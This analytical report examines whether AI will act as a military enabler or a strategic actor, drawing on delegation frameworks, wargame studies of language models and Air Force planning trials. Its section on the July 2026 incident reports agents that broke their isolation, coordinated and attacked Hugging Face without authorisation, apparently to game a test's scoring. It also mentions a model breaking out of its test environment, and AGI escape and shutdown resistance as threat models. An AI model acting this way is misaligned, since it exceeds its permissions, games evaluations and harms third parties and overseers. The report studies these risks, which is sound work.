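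| Empowered nonexperts | AGI explains to untrained people, step by step, how to make dangerous weapons | Individuals and small groups |
| Artificial entities | An AGI gets out onto computer networks, acts against its makers' intentions and perhaps resists shutdown | The AGI itself |
| Instability | Governments racing towards AGI misjudge each other and strike or arm first | Governments acting on what they believe |

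Systemic shifts are the enabler view under another name, and Mitre supports them with Horowitz's earlier research on how military innovations spread. The actor literature covers both wonder weapons and artificial entities, but they raise different concerns. A wonder weapon does what its owner wants, so the danger depends on who owns it, whereas an artificial entity is also a danger to its owner. Mitre's examples of the two both involve hacking, and one model could be capable of both. Testing how well it could break into a network would not reveal whether it would do so unasked.

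Progress on one of these risks could also make another worse, as Mitre stressed in a June 2025 talk that NSI's *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025) summarises. For example, a government that hurries to get a wonder weapon before its rival has less time to check that it can control its own AI. Aschenbrenner makes a similar point when he argues for a large American lead. He says that with a two-year lead, the United States could slow down for safety at a critical moment, whereas with a two-month lead it almost certainly would not.

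None of Mitre's five problems is quite that of an AI serving as a state's strategist. A human general could order the use of a wonder weapon, which might be a single piece of software. Aschenbrenner could therefore be right that AI will upset the military balance even if no AI ever plans a campaign. Conversely, an AI could plan campaigns brilliantly but invent nothing, leaving its side to fight with the weapons it already had.

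Some military writers also take the actor view. *Strong Artificial Intelligence*, an article from the Marine Corps University Press, forecasts AGI within a decade or sooner and combines both versions. It urges the "Free World" to win the race to AGI, but warns that whichever side reached superintelligence would still face existential risks.

### Four premises

Aschenbrenner, Kokotajlo and colleagues, and Hendrycks and colleagues share much of an argument that one can set out in four premises:

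1. AI will exceed people at planning and research.
2. Its owners can copy it and run it fast, so it acts as a huge workforce.
3. That skill turns into military power quickly.
4. The lead grows before rivals catch up.

If all four premises are true, the first state to have such an AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, or something close to it. Someone can find each premise plausible and still doubt the conclusion. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true would be about 24%. But strength in one premise can partly make up for weakness in another. For example, a state with a ten-year lead could turn skill into weapons slowly and still gain the advantage.

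Simulations and trials of AI models bear on the first premise. The third depends largely on factories, enemy resistance and nuclear weapons. The second and fourth are mainly claims about computing and about competition between AI developers.

### How large a workforce copying would create

Training a large model takes far more computing power than running it, so when training ends, the developer can use the same machines to run a great many copies. Dividing the computation used in training by the computation one copy needs in a year gives an estimate of how many.

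Karnofsky uses estimates from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and supposes that a model able to do roughly any remote worker's job arrives around 2036. He estimates that several hundred million copies could then run for about a year each. That is more than a thousand times the staff of Intel or Google, over a hundred times the active and reserve strength of the US armed forces, and between 5% and 10% of the world's working-age population. Since the copies could earn money and rent more computers, he expects their number to grow.

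The result depends heavily on the inputs. *AI 2027* puts the training of GPT-4 at 2 × 10²⁵ operations, and gives OpenBrain data centres that can train a model with 10²⁸. Suppose, for illustration, that a copy as capable as a person needed 10¹⁴ operations per second. It would use about 3 × 10²¹ in a year, so the computation used to train a 10²⁸ model could run about three million copies for a year. If each copy needed 10¹⁶ operations per second, the number would fall to about 30,000. That is still ten times OpenBrain's human staff of about 3,000, but about ten thousand times smaller than Karnofsky's figure.

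Hendrycks and colleagues calculate that 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working at 100 times human pace, would do as much work as a million people. As a cautious case, they consider only a tenfold speed-up in AI development, enough to fit a decade of progress into a year. Caution is reasonable because running more copies leaves fewer chips for the experiments that researchers need. In *AI 2027*, whose measure of research speed includes the time experiments take, Agent-2 is almost as good as the best human research engineers but only triples the pace of OpenBrain's work on algorithms.

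Copies of one model also share its blind spots. Ten thousand human analysts make different mistakes, and some of them will catch errors that others make. An enemy who found a deception that fooled one copy of a model could expect it to fool most of the other copies.

Hacking is probably the best case for the second premise. Mitre asked the senators what the government would do if a laboratory announced a model that could produce, at the touch of a button, the equivalent of a million programmers, each as good as the top 1% of human programmers. Searching software for weaknesses is easy to split into separate jobs, and a computer can often check whether an attack works. A campaign plan is harder to split up and check. A thousand copies of a model could examine a thousand variants of the plan overnight, but they would not make the next reconnaissance photograph arrive any sooner.

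Hendrycks and colleagues note that thorough human review also holds machines to a human pace, so a government that insists on approving its AI's decisions loses part of the advantage of running many copies. An AI that had escaped would not have this limit, but it would have to find its own computers. There is little doubt that AIs can be copied, since developers already run many copies of every model they sell. It is far less certain how much useful military work a million copies would do.

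### Whether the lead would grow

Horowitz disputes the fourth premise in *AGI and the Future of Warfare*, a ChinaTalk interview with him and Shashank Joshi, the defence editor of The Economist. He argues that the claim that AGI will transform war assumes AGI will arrive all at once and bring a jump in abilities. AI might instead keep improving without any such moment, with armed forces adopting it as it improves. He thinks people could still be arguing in fifteen years about whether AGI has arrived, because they tend to stop calling something AI once computers can do it. Mitre and Predd, who take the prospect of AGI seriously, also call its threshold "unknown, potentially unknowable" in their essay on RAND's work.

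Horowitz also doubts that building AGI first would settle the competition between powers. Jordan Schneider, the interviewer, asked whether one power might attack another to stop it from building AGI first. Horowitz answered that the attacker would have to believe that the first AGI would cancel out everything its rivals had, that coming second would be worthless, and that its own spies could tell it what to hit and when. A government with even slight doubts would rather try to catch up than start a war with a nuclear power. Horowitz also worries that American companies will make the breakthroughs but the US government will be slow to use them, so that China makes them later but benefits sooner.

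Schneider cites the Chinese company DeepSeek as support for his view. He says a Cold War rival needed about three years to follow the first hydrogen bomb, whereas DeepSeek needed about three months, helped by distillation, which means training a new model on the output of a stronger one. Mark Leonard makes a broader prediction in a book on AI and geopolitics edited by Hal Brands. Alnajar's review of the book quotes him as writing that AI "will get commodified, erasing any first-mover advantage". Brands argues that stability rests on American advantage, but he writes in his conclusion that first movers are "eventually overtaken".

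Kokotajlo and colleagues, who hold the actor view, assume lags of about the same size. In their scenario, OpenBrain's competitors are three to nine months behind, and by early 2026 a publicly released open-weights model, whose parameters anyone can download, at least matches OpenBrain's previous public model. They disagree with Horowitz about how much a lead of a few months matters.

Their reasoning depends on AI speeding up AI research. They attribute about half of current AI progress to better algorithms and the rest to more computing power. If a leading company's AI triples the speed of its algorithmic work while its computing power grows at the same rate as before, its overall progress doubles, since half of it goes at the old speed and half at three times that speed. A rival six months behind is then a year behind, measured in progress at the old rate. If the AI made algorithmic work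 100 times faster, and kept doing so, those six months would be worth about 25 years. The rival could stay six months behind on the calendar while the difference between the two models became enormous. A three-month lag is therefore weak evidence against the fourth premise unless one also knows how fast the leader is moving.

Kokotajlo and colleagues themselves give the main qualification. If the cost of training a model as good as GPT-4 had been halving every year, a hundredfold speed-up would make it halve every 3.65 days, but perhaps only five to ten more times before it reached physical limits. The leader would make five to ten years of ordinary progress in 18 to 37 days and then stall. A rival six months behind would reach the same limits and close the gap. On these numbers, the lead would be very large for some months and then shrink, unless the leader discovered a new approach with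 limits of its own. A government would have to turn its advantage into usable military power within those months, so the fourth premise gives the argument little support without the third.

Distillation needs access to the stronger model, so a leading company could make it much harder by keeping its best systems for internal use. Rivals could still steal the model, and Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could do so easily. A thief willing to take more risks might overtake the owner. Aschenbrenner thinks the United States could hold its lead if the laboratories improved their security soon. Hendrycks and colleagues think defending AI companies against the most capable states is implausible. It could take years of extreme effort and would drive away foreign researchers, including the Chinese nationals who make up more than a tenth of the research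 staff at most American AI companies.

They therefore expect rivals to sabotage any project that gets far ahead, a situation they call "mutual assured AI malfunction". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, rivals would be left with the threat of missile attack, which would be dangerously unstable. Better security would thus make a lead harder to steal but also give rivals more reason to bomb the project. Karl Mueller argues in the volume edited by Mitre and colleagues that the fear of an AI-enabled disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike were technically impossible.

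There is still little evidence that research is compounding. OpenAI's agents completed more of the OpenAI staff's research and engineering tasks in October 2026 than in March, but METR's staff judged none of the models' new test designs useful. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a similar weakness in their scenario. Agent-2 writes and runs experiments almost as well as the top human experts, but it chooses which experiments are worth running only as well as a scientist at the 25th percentile of OpenBrain's staff.

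If rivals can quickly copy new models, one state is less likely to keep a lasting advantage, but this does little to rule out an AI with aims of its own. Karnofsky compares the number and resources of all AIs with those of all humans, so his argument does not depend on which country built them. If rivals copy each new model within months, more organisations will be running systems capable of escape, and the least careful organisation may be the first to lose control.

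## Degrees of delegation between a tool and a strategic actor

A language model can summarise intercepted phone calls for an analyst, who decides what to do. The same model can also run for days as an agent without human supervision. The two uses differ in delegation, meaning how much of the goal-setting, planning, approval and action people hand over to the system. Most military AI falls somewhere between a tool and a strategic actor, so forecasters need a way to describe intermediate degrees of delegation.

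### General-purpose and autonomous are separate properties

"General-purpose" describes how a technology spreads through an economy, while "autonomous" describes how much one system does without a person. Electricity is general-purpose but has no autonomy, whereas Israel's Harpy missile, which attacks radars, has a single use but considerable autonomy. *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) lists the Harpy among weapons that have long been able to select and attack a target without a person's input at the time. AI could be both general-purpose and autonomous. *Ethics in Global Competition Over Military AI* (Black, 2025) calls it a family of general-purpose technologies that may become "an actor in warfighting".

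AI developers also call a single model general-purpose if customers can adapt it to many tasks. The Belfer Center's *Code, Command, and Conflict*, written by a Harvard study group, uses the word this way, and its definition of AI allows for "varying degrees of autonomy". AI can be general-purpose in either sense regardless of how many decisions people leave to it.

### Four questions about delegation

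Holden Karnofsky argued in 2011 that advanced AI could remain a tool. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (Gwern Branwen, 2016) quotes his definition, which uses Google Maps as an example. Google Maps scores the possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can ignore. An agent would do the same calculation and then carry out the result.

Karnofsky's distinction concerns only who approves an act. A military forecaster needs to ask four questions:

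1. Who sets the goal?
2. Who makes the plan?
3. Who approves each act?
4. For how long does the system run unattended?

Goals vary in breadth, and a government leaves a system far more to decide by ordering it to win a war than by ordering it to destroy one bridge. The quality of human approval also varies. Approval is only a formality when the officer giving it has no time to look at the evidence or could not understand it.

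The answer to one question is not enough to make a system a strategic actor. A sea mine can lie unattended for months and explode without anyone's approval, but people chose its purpose and position, and it makes no plans. The table applies the questions to three existing cases and two hypothetical ones (the campaign plan and the system with aims of its own).

| Case | Goal | Plan | Approval of each act | Time unattended |
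|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone that guides itself over the last stretch | Pilot and unit | Pilot, with software steering at the end | Pilot, before the software takes over | Seconds to a minute or so |
| US targeting software in 2026 | Government and commanders | Officers, using options the software prepares | Officers, often with little time | Short, by official accounts |
| Campaign plan written by a model | Government | Model | Commander, in name | Depends on how often people review it |
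| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | OpenAI set a test, and the agents added a target | Agents | Nobody | Days |
| System with aims of its own | The system | The system | Nobody | No fixed limit |

### The guided drone

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the link between a small attack drone and its pilot just before impact. Joshi told ChinaTalk that average pilots hit their targets perhaps 15–20% of the time and elite units up to 70–75%. Drones that use AI to recognise the target and steer themselves over the last 100 metres to 2 kilometres hit more than 80% of the time, and their operators need about 30 minutes of training. On these figures, an average pilot uses five to seven drones per hit without the software and between one and two with it. Joshi's figures come from conversations with pilots and from companies that build the systems, not from a controlled comparison.

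The pilot delegates very little, because a person has already picked the target and a drone flying at 100 kilometres per hour covers the last two kilometres in 72 seconds. Wood and colleagues think reliability is the main worry with such weapons. They cite a South Korean anti-tank missile whose maker advertises training on more than 800,000 images.

Delegation grows as one person takes charge of more weapons. Horowitz imagines an operator overseeing about 50 drones, each of which flies its last two kilometres alone. If all 50 began that final approach together and completed it in under 75 seconds, the operator would have less than a second and a half to consider each one. Human approval would then be a much weaker check, even though the software in each drone had not improved.

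### Targeting software in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began large-scale strikes on Iran on 28 February 2026. Manson (2026) reports in *US military relying on AI as tool to speed Iran operations* that American forces used the Maven Smart System, which combines more than 150 data sources and includes Claude among its language models. Captain Timothy Hawkins, a spokesman for US Central Command, told her that AI tools help people make faster decisions but do not "make targeting decisions".

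Maven does some tactical planning, however. Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026) describes a demonstration in which the system turned a detected threat into a targeting workflow, weighed the available weapons and aircraft, and gave a commander options. People still decided the war's aims and which kinds of target mattered.

The pace of the strikes makes it harder to know how much the officers' approval meant. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In the Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, Patricia Brennan, an Air Force lieutenant colonel, puts the American total at more than 13,000 in 38 days. These figures average about one target every 86 seconds on the first day and one every four minutes over the whole period. The averages do not show how long anyone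 spent on a target, because many teams work at once and can prepare targets in advance. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators' time for review is "exceedingly small".

On the first day a strike hit a girls' school in Minab and killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Press reports blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI, but the Pentagon has not published its investigation, so it is unclear how much the software contributed. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that copies existing procedures can speed up that kind of error, and he thinks the greatest danger is that nobody checks the results afterwards.

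Policy also determines how much authority people keep to approve decisions. According to Newsmax, the Pentagon broke with Anthropic after the company demanded that nobody use its model for fully automated strikes. A government could relax such a rule at any time.

Faster targeting did not settle the war. Brennan cites a claim by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, that the United States met its military objectives in under forty days. According to press reports, Cooper was telling Washington by July that the target list was mostly exhausted. O'Connor writes that in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and some of the oil tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Feldstein says the systems do not address whether more strikes bring victory. The people who set the goal still have to judge that, even when software finds targets faster.

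### A campaign plan the commander cannot check

Suppose a government gives a model its war aims, a list of its forces and its intelligence about the enemy. The model writes a forty-day plan with hundreds of linked moves. The commander's staff can check whether there is enough fuel and whether the ships can arrive on time, but not whether a feint in the second week is necessary or whether the enemy will react as the model predicts. The commander approves the plan because the model's earlier plans did well in war games.

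The arrangement formally resembles Maven, since a government sets the goal and an officer gives approval. But the model has planned the campaign, and the officer signs mostly out of trust in its record. Commanders already sign human-written plans too large for one person to check, which makes the difference smaller. But they can question the officers who wrote those plans, who know different things and have reasons to disagree with one another. Questioning a model might produce a convincing explanation without showing whether the plan is sound.

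Reliance on AI could also weaken officers' ability to check its plans. A writer in The Cipher Brief welcomes agents that explore thousands of possible courses of action, but warns that automated planning could erode officers' critical analysis, with effects that compound over generations. *Beyond Linear Planning*, an article in a Marine Corps University journal, proposes bringing agents into campaign planning and treats planning as continuing during the fighting. If a model keeps revising its plan, the commander's original approval soon covers little of it, and the commander must either approve each revision or let the system proceed without doing so.

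The plan might also recommend more delegation. According to *Tools want to become agents*, a tool asked for the best plan should consider all its owner's resources, and the AI itself may be the most useful of these, so the best plan may give it a job. A model could sincerely advise a general to let it run the air defences, and a general who could not check the rest of the plan could not check that advice either.

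Michael Mazarr's experiments address the separate question of whether current models can plan this well. Goldfarb and Lindsay would add that even with an excellent predictor, people must still judge which outcomes are worth pursuing. The four questions remain useful whether or not models plan well, because a commander could come to depend on a mediocre plan as easily as on a brilliant one.

### The July 2026 attack and a system with its own aims

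OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face on 11–13 July 2026. METR, which investigated independently, counted about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another but exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out. It later paused part of its model training for two weeks.

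OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills, but nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. The agents chose the target and the plan, no person approved the attack, and their developer took a week to identify them. By these measures, people had delegated more to the agents than to Maven, although OpenAI never decided to delegate an attack.

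The agents were still far from being strategic actors. The attack lasted three days, and nothing METR reported suggests they had an aim that would have outlasted the test. Their cooperation is some evidence for Karnofsky's assumption that AIs might coordinate against people's wishes. But they all came from one company and were taking the same kind of test, so the incident is weak evidence about whether AIs from rival developers would cooperate.

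A system with aims of its own would differ from all existing cases because it would set the goal itself. *AGI isn't just a technology* treats agency as a spectrum, and distinguishes a system that decides to kill people and plans how to do it from one that kills them by accident or through misuse. On the evidence so far, Minab belongs with the accidents. In July the agents did choose to break in, but apparently to do what people had asked of them. A system with its own aims might also keep pursuing them after its developer had ended the task.

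### Whether tools tend to become agents

If delegation stayed where it was in 2026, the enabler view would describe most military AI. Whether it can stay there is an older dispute. Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argues that AI can become extremely capable without becoming a single agent. He describes a growing collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating text, designing a part or checking another service's design. One of these services is developing new services, so AI could speed up its own progress without any individual system rewriting itself. In his model, agents are useful products, and people can have superhuman planning without handing over control.

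Branwen gives two reasons to expect the opposite, the first of which is economic. If a person takes up a fraction *h* of the time a process needs, speeding up everything else can make the process at most 1/*h* times faster. For example, an automated trading system can at most double its pace if a person accounts for half the time it takes to decide. As the software improves, its owner gains more by removing the person.

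His other reason is that agents should be more intelligent. A system that can act can choose which data to learn from, when to look something up and how long to think, so it should learn better than a system that only receives data. He adds that an agent can always behave as a tool by only offering advice, so with enough experience to learn when acting helps, it should do at least as well as the tool. This argument leaves out the harm an agent can do by acting when it should not, which matters a great deal when the agent has weapons. He accepts that regulation and fear of rare disasters may slow adoption, but expects the pressure to adopt agents to persist.

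Later events support parts of both arguments. Language models gained much of their knowledge by predicting existing text, without acting on the world, which counts against the strongest form of Branwen's claim about learning. Companies then gave the models tools and used them as agents, as his economic argument would suggest. Single models that do many jobs have partly replaced Drexler's specialised services, although developers still adapt those models to particular tasks.

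Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that training an AI to be more effective tends to make it more driven, whatever its engineers want. One of their examples is an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment to repair a faulty test. If they are right, a company could sell a tool and deliver something closer to an agent. The July attack fits their argument, though one incident cannot show how strong the tendency is.

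### Military competition and "agentic warfare"

Drexler and Branwen largely agree about fast combat. Drexler expects forces to give AI tactical tasks such as controlling defensive missiles, because a side that reacts at human speed may lose. They differ over strategy, where Drexler argues that plans unfold over a long time, so the quality of a decision matters more than its speed. An AI able to make excellent decisions could equally well suggest excellent options, and a leader in a hurry could choose among them quickly. Leaders could also approve fast responses in advance, as in American nuclear strategy. He therefore expects senior decision-makers to keep their authority unless somebody forces them out.

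If a person takes 10 of the 12 seconds needed to launch a defensive missile, removing the person saves most of the time. If a commander spends two days considering a forty-day campaign, removing the commander saves only 5%, because the ships travel no faster. This supports Drexler, but the proportion could change. If both sides fought mostly in computer networks and a campaign took three days, two days of deliberation would be ruinous.

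His argument also assumes that the person choosing from the list understands it. Branwen points to "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. At first, grandmasters chose the moves and used software to catch blunders. Later, people mainly picked among moves the software suggested, and from around 2007 they increasingly lost games by intervening. War lacks the fixed rules and agreed way to win that chess has, so a commander may remain useful much longer, especially in deciding what counts as winning. But a commander whose choices made the plan worse would face the same pressure to stop choosing.

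Proposals for "agentic warfare" would extend delegation into planning. The Washington Times (2026) describes a report in which two Scale AI executives complain that American operational plans take two years to write and are often out of date when printed. They want networks of agents that watch the battlefield, plan, test and execute faster than any officer could. Scale AI's *Agentic Warfare* predicts that the first nation to make full use of such systems in military decision-making will shape the century. In War on the Rocks, two Scale AI executives and a co-author write that forces that fail to adapt would be like cavalry facing tanks, and disclose the company's commercial interest. Scale AI's prediction relies on the same mechanism as the enabler view, in which a nation gains an advantage by adopting a technology faster than its rivals, even though the technology here is an agent.

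Staff reform would be a more modest change. CSIS's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations* proposes replacing large headquarters, which descend from Napoleon's, with smaller staffs that use AI. The think tank argues that AI can cut decision times from days to minutes and that China could disrupt large, centralised staffs. A smaller staff would have fewer people to check the software, so the reform could weaken approval even if every order still needed an officer's signature.

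Scale AI itself qualifies the case for autonomy. In policy briefs from June 2026, it calls AI "unreliable without humans" and recommends having military experts both "in the loop", where they must approve an action, and "on the loop", where they watch and can intervene. Under these proposals, people would still set the goals, but agents would do much more of the planning and run for longer between checks.

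A writer in Small Wars Journal goes further, arguing that between two armed forces with AGI, the side that pauses for human approval will lose. The writer still wants people to decide whether to start a war, because false alarms have come close to causing nuclear war, but would let defences respond without permission once an enemy attacked. The Iran war cannot test the claim, since Iran had nothing comparable to Maven. It does show that a great advantage in speed can fail to produce a political result, which people who argue for speed tend to overlook.

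### Which cases each view describes

The enabler view describes the guided drone and Maven well. Their value came from fitting software to weapons, data and trained people, and in Iran the result depended heavily on what leaders wanted the strikes to achieve. An actor theorist would be wrong to take the figure of 1,000 targets a day as evidence that a machine was running the war. The enabler view misdescribes the July attack, because no organisation adopted the agents for that purpose, and it would describe a system with its own aims even less well.

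The actor view fits the hypothetical system by definition. It also rightly draws attention to the agents' choice of an unauthorised target in July, but treating them as a party to a war would be an exaggeration.

A campaign plan that a model writes and a commander approves without checking is the hardest case for both views. Those who treat AI as an enabling technology would see a planning aid and a commander who still signs the orders, while those who treat it as a strategic actor might wait for a formal handover of command that never happens. How much authority has shifted to the model depends on how often the commander rejects or rewrites its plans for sound reasons. An armed force could count how often this happens, but its rivals would find the number very hard to discover.

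## How AI models perform as strategists in simulations and trials

The actor view assumes that AI will plan better than people. Researchers have tested parts of this assumption by setting language models against one another in simulated crises and by giving models and human experts the same problem. The US Air Force has also timed planning software against its own staff. Most of these tests measure something narrower than the ability to run a campaign, and several measure whether a model is dangerous rather than whether it is a good strategist.

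### Crisis games between models

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) was the first well-known study of this kind. It simulated eight fictional countries, all run by copies of the same language model, over 14 one-day turns. On each turn, a country could send messages and take up to three other actions from a list of 27, ranging from trade agreements to nuclear strikes. A separate model, GPT-3.5, then described the consequences. The researchers ran the simulation with each of five models: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2, Llama 2 and a version of GPT-4 without the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm.

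All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even when the game began without a conflict. The countries tended to enter arms races, and in rare cases a model used nuclear weapons. The models of 2026 are several generations newer, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) of King's College London tested newer models in a harder game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. One state had better technology and more warheads, while the other had a bigger army and a leader inclined to take risks. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

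On each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast its opponent's next move, announced what it intended to do and then chose an action, which could differ from the one it had announced. Both sides chose simultaneously. The 30 possible actions came from the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn's idea of an escalation ladder and ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models saw only descriptions of the actions, but Payne gave each one a number, with 450 for the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 for all-out war. The side that chose the higher number gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a side that gained enough won outright. Nuclear actions also carried a 5–15% chance of an accident that escalated them further, and the opponent never learned that it was an accident.

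Nine of the games had no deadline before the 40-turn limit. In the other twelve, the models were told that the crisis would end on a specific turn.

| Model | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline | Games in which it reached 450 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 wins, 0 losses | 2 wins, 4 losses | 86% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 wins, 4 losses | 6 wins, 2 losses | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 win, 3 losses | 3 wins, 5 losses | 79% |

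Payne concludes that the models reason about strategy in sophisticated ways, and some of their play supports this. At low levels of escalation, Claude did what it had announced 84% of the time. At higher levels, it went further than it had announced in 60–70% of its actions, and its opponents did not adjust even though they could see its record. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' moves were off by an average of 85 points.

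The models also made serious mistakes. In one game, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11 of 12 when it misread GPT-5.2's failure to carry out an earlier nuclear threat as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic nuclear attack and won. On two other occasions, GPT-5.2 destroyed Gemini just after Gemini had cited GPT-5.2's habit of doing less than it announced.

GPT-5.2's reversal under deadlines is the most striking result, but it comes from only twelve games against other models. If its six wins had been distributed randomly among those games, all six would have been in games with deadlines about 3% of the time, so the difference is probably more than luck. But because the deadlines were part of particular scenarios, Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of the rest of the scenario. Three of the four games GPT-5.2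 lost without a deadline were also against Claude, the strongest player in that condition.

The win rates don't measure how good any of the three models is at strategy, because every game had a winner and three poor strategists would have produced a ranking too. No human played, so Payne can't say how a general or a diplomat would have done against Claude.

Payne's results on nuclear weapons may be less alarming than they look. In 95% of games at least one side reached 450 or higher, and no model ever chose any of the eight options for making concessions or surrendering. Payne suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in, or that they saw any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that the rules rewarded escalation. The side that escalated further gained territory, so a competent human who wanted to win would seldom have conceded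 either. Separating these explanations would require running the game again with rules that sometimes reward restraint.

The 95% figure may also overstate how often the models fired nuclear weapons, because it includes threats of strategic attack, which rank above tactical use on the ladder. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once, and the other two times an accident moved GPT-5.2 up from a lower rung.

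In *AI as Strategist*, RAND political scientist Mazarr (2026) describes a more informal experiment. He gave Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini strategy scenarios, had them react to one another's moves and then asked them to discuss what had happened. He calls the evidence "admittedly anecdotal" because it comes from few scenarios and models. It suggested to him that AI strategists would exchange dozens of moves a day, constantly probing for an advantage, and that models aware of the risks of escalation could still be drawn into a spiral. Payne saw something similar when Claude wrote that it might be underestimating the risks of escalating further, then issued a strategic nuclear threat on the same turn.

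Mazarr worries mostly that if governments let models make strategy at machine speed, leaders might be unable to follow or stop the resulting contest. This could happen even with models that plan no better than people, if they plan much faster, so his experiments give little support to the claim that AI will be the better strategist.

### The same crisis for models and experts

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 people with academic, military, intelligence or government backgrounds play a wargame in 48 teams. The teams advised the American president in a crisis set in 2026, in which a US carrier group faced many Chinese militia boats near Taiwan. In the first of two moves, they set the rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. In the second, they responded after the weapon misfired and caused Chinese casualties.

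The researchers then gave the crisis to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o and told each model to simulate a team of six, including its discussion. They ran 80 games for each configuration. For 16 of the 21 available actions, there was no statistically significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the experts chose them. The same was true of 10 actions for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o.

The most advanced of the three models therefore agreed with the experts least, but it didn't necessarily plan worse. Lamparth and colleagues designed the crisis to have no best answer, so a model that departed from the experts might have been wiser, more reckless or neither. The experts and the models also never played against each other. A team's actions in the first move didn't affect the second, whereas in a campaign each decision limits later ones.

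Other findings reveal weaknesses that would matter in a planning staff. The simulated advisers rarely disagreed, even when told to debate, and the researchers describe their discussions as a "farcical harmony". Without objections, a staff loses much of the benefit of having several advisers. Telling the models that every adviser was a strict pacifist, or that every adviser was an aggressive sociopath, made no significant difference to their choices.

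The briefing normally listed the president's priorities, which were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the carrier group and avoid escalating the crisis. Surprisingly, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often when the briefing included these priorities. GPT-4 and GPT-4o did not fire more often, but both became less likely to choose a rule of holding fire unless fired upon.

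Lamparth and colleagues expected better models to produce better discussions, and the language models of 2026 are much better than GPT-4o at most tasks. Payne tested newer models, but not against human experts. The 2024 comparison is therefore still useful for its method but is weak evidence of how a current model would perform. It is also not wholly independent of Rivera and colleagues' study, because Max Lamparth and Jacquelyn Schneider worked on both.

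### The Air Force's planning trials

The US Air Force has produced the best evidence that software can plan better than military staff, though only for small problems. In 2025 it held three experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. Companies and a military software team wrote planning tools, with only two weeks to write them in DASH 2. The Air Force compared the results with the work of its battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during combat. Commanders usually want to choose from several possible ways of carrying out a mission, which military planners call courses of action.

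The first DASH event took place in April 2025, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions*. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports the Air Force's claim that AI made planning there seven times as fast, with no more mistakes than people made. More detail is available on the two later trials.

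| Trial | Task | Human staff | AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Match weapons to targets | 3 options in about 16 minutes | 10 options in about 8 seconds |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan operations that combine air forces with others, such as space and cyber | About 19 minutes, 48% of plans usable | Under a minute, 97% usable from the best tool |

Officials and reporters have given very different figures for the speed gain in DASH 2. A wait of sixteen minutes is 120 times as long as one of eight seconds, while Breaking Defense calculated a 400-fold difference using the time per option. *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management* (Collins, 2026) quotes Colonel John Ohlund, the programme's leader, as saying that the machines made recommendations 16 times as fast. His figure may include time people spent working with the software, because the final demonstrations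 compared crews on their own with crews using the tools.

Accuracy was less impressive. The U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the software was about as accurate as people, and that one correction to one company's algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Major General Robert Claude, an officer on the programme, told reporters that some of the plans would not have worked because of subtle errors, such as choosing a sensor unsuited to the weather. He expected that people would need to check the plans for the foreseeable future.

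Checking the options is difficult because there are so many. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. If 70% were valid, about 90 of each 300 would contain an error that takes an expert to spot. The software ranked its suggestions, but this helps only if the ranking is sound.

People who expect superhuman planners could most reasonably cite DASH 3. In *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, the Air Force's own account, Henley reports that the best tool took less than a minute and that 97% of its courses of action were viable and tactically valid, twice the rate for human staff. The software and the staff received the same briefing of about 20 pages, and neither had seen the problems before. According to Ohlund, the staff, unlike the software, tended to forget or misremember details under pressure.

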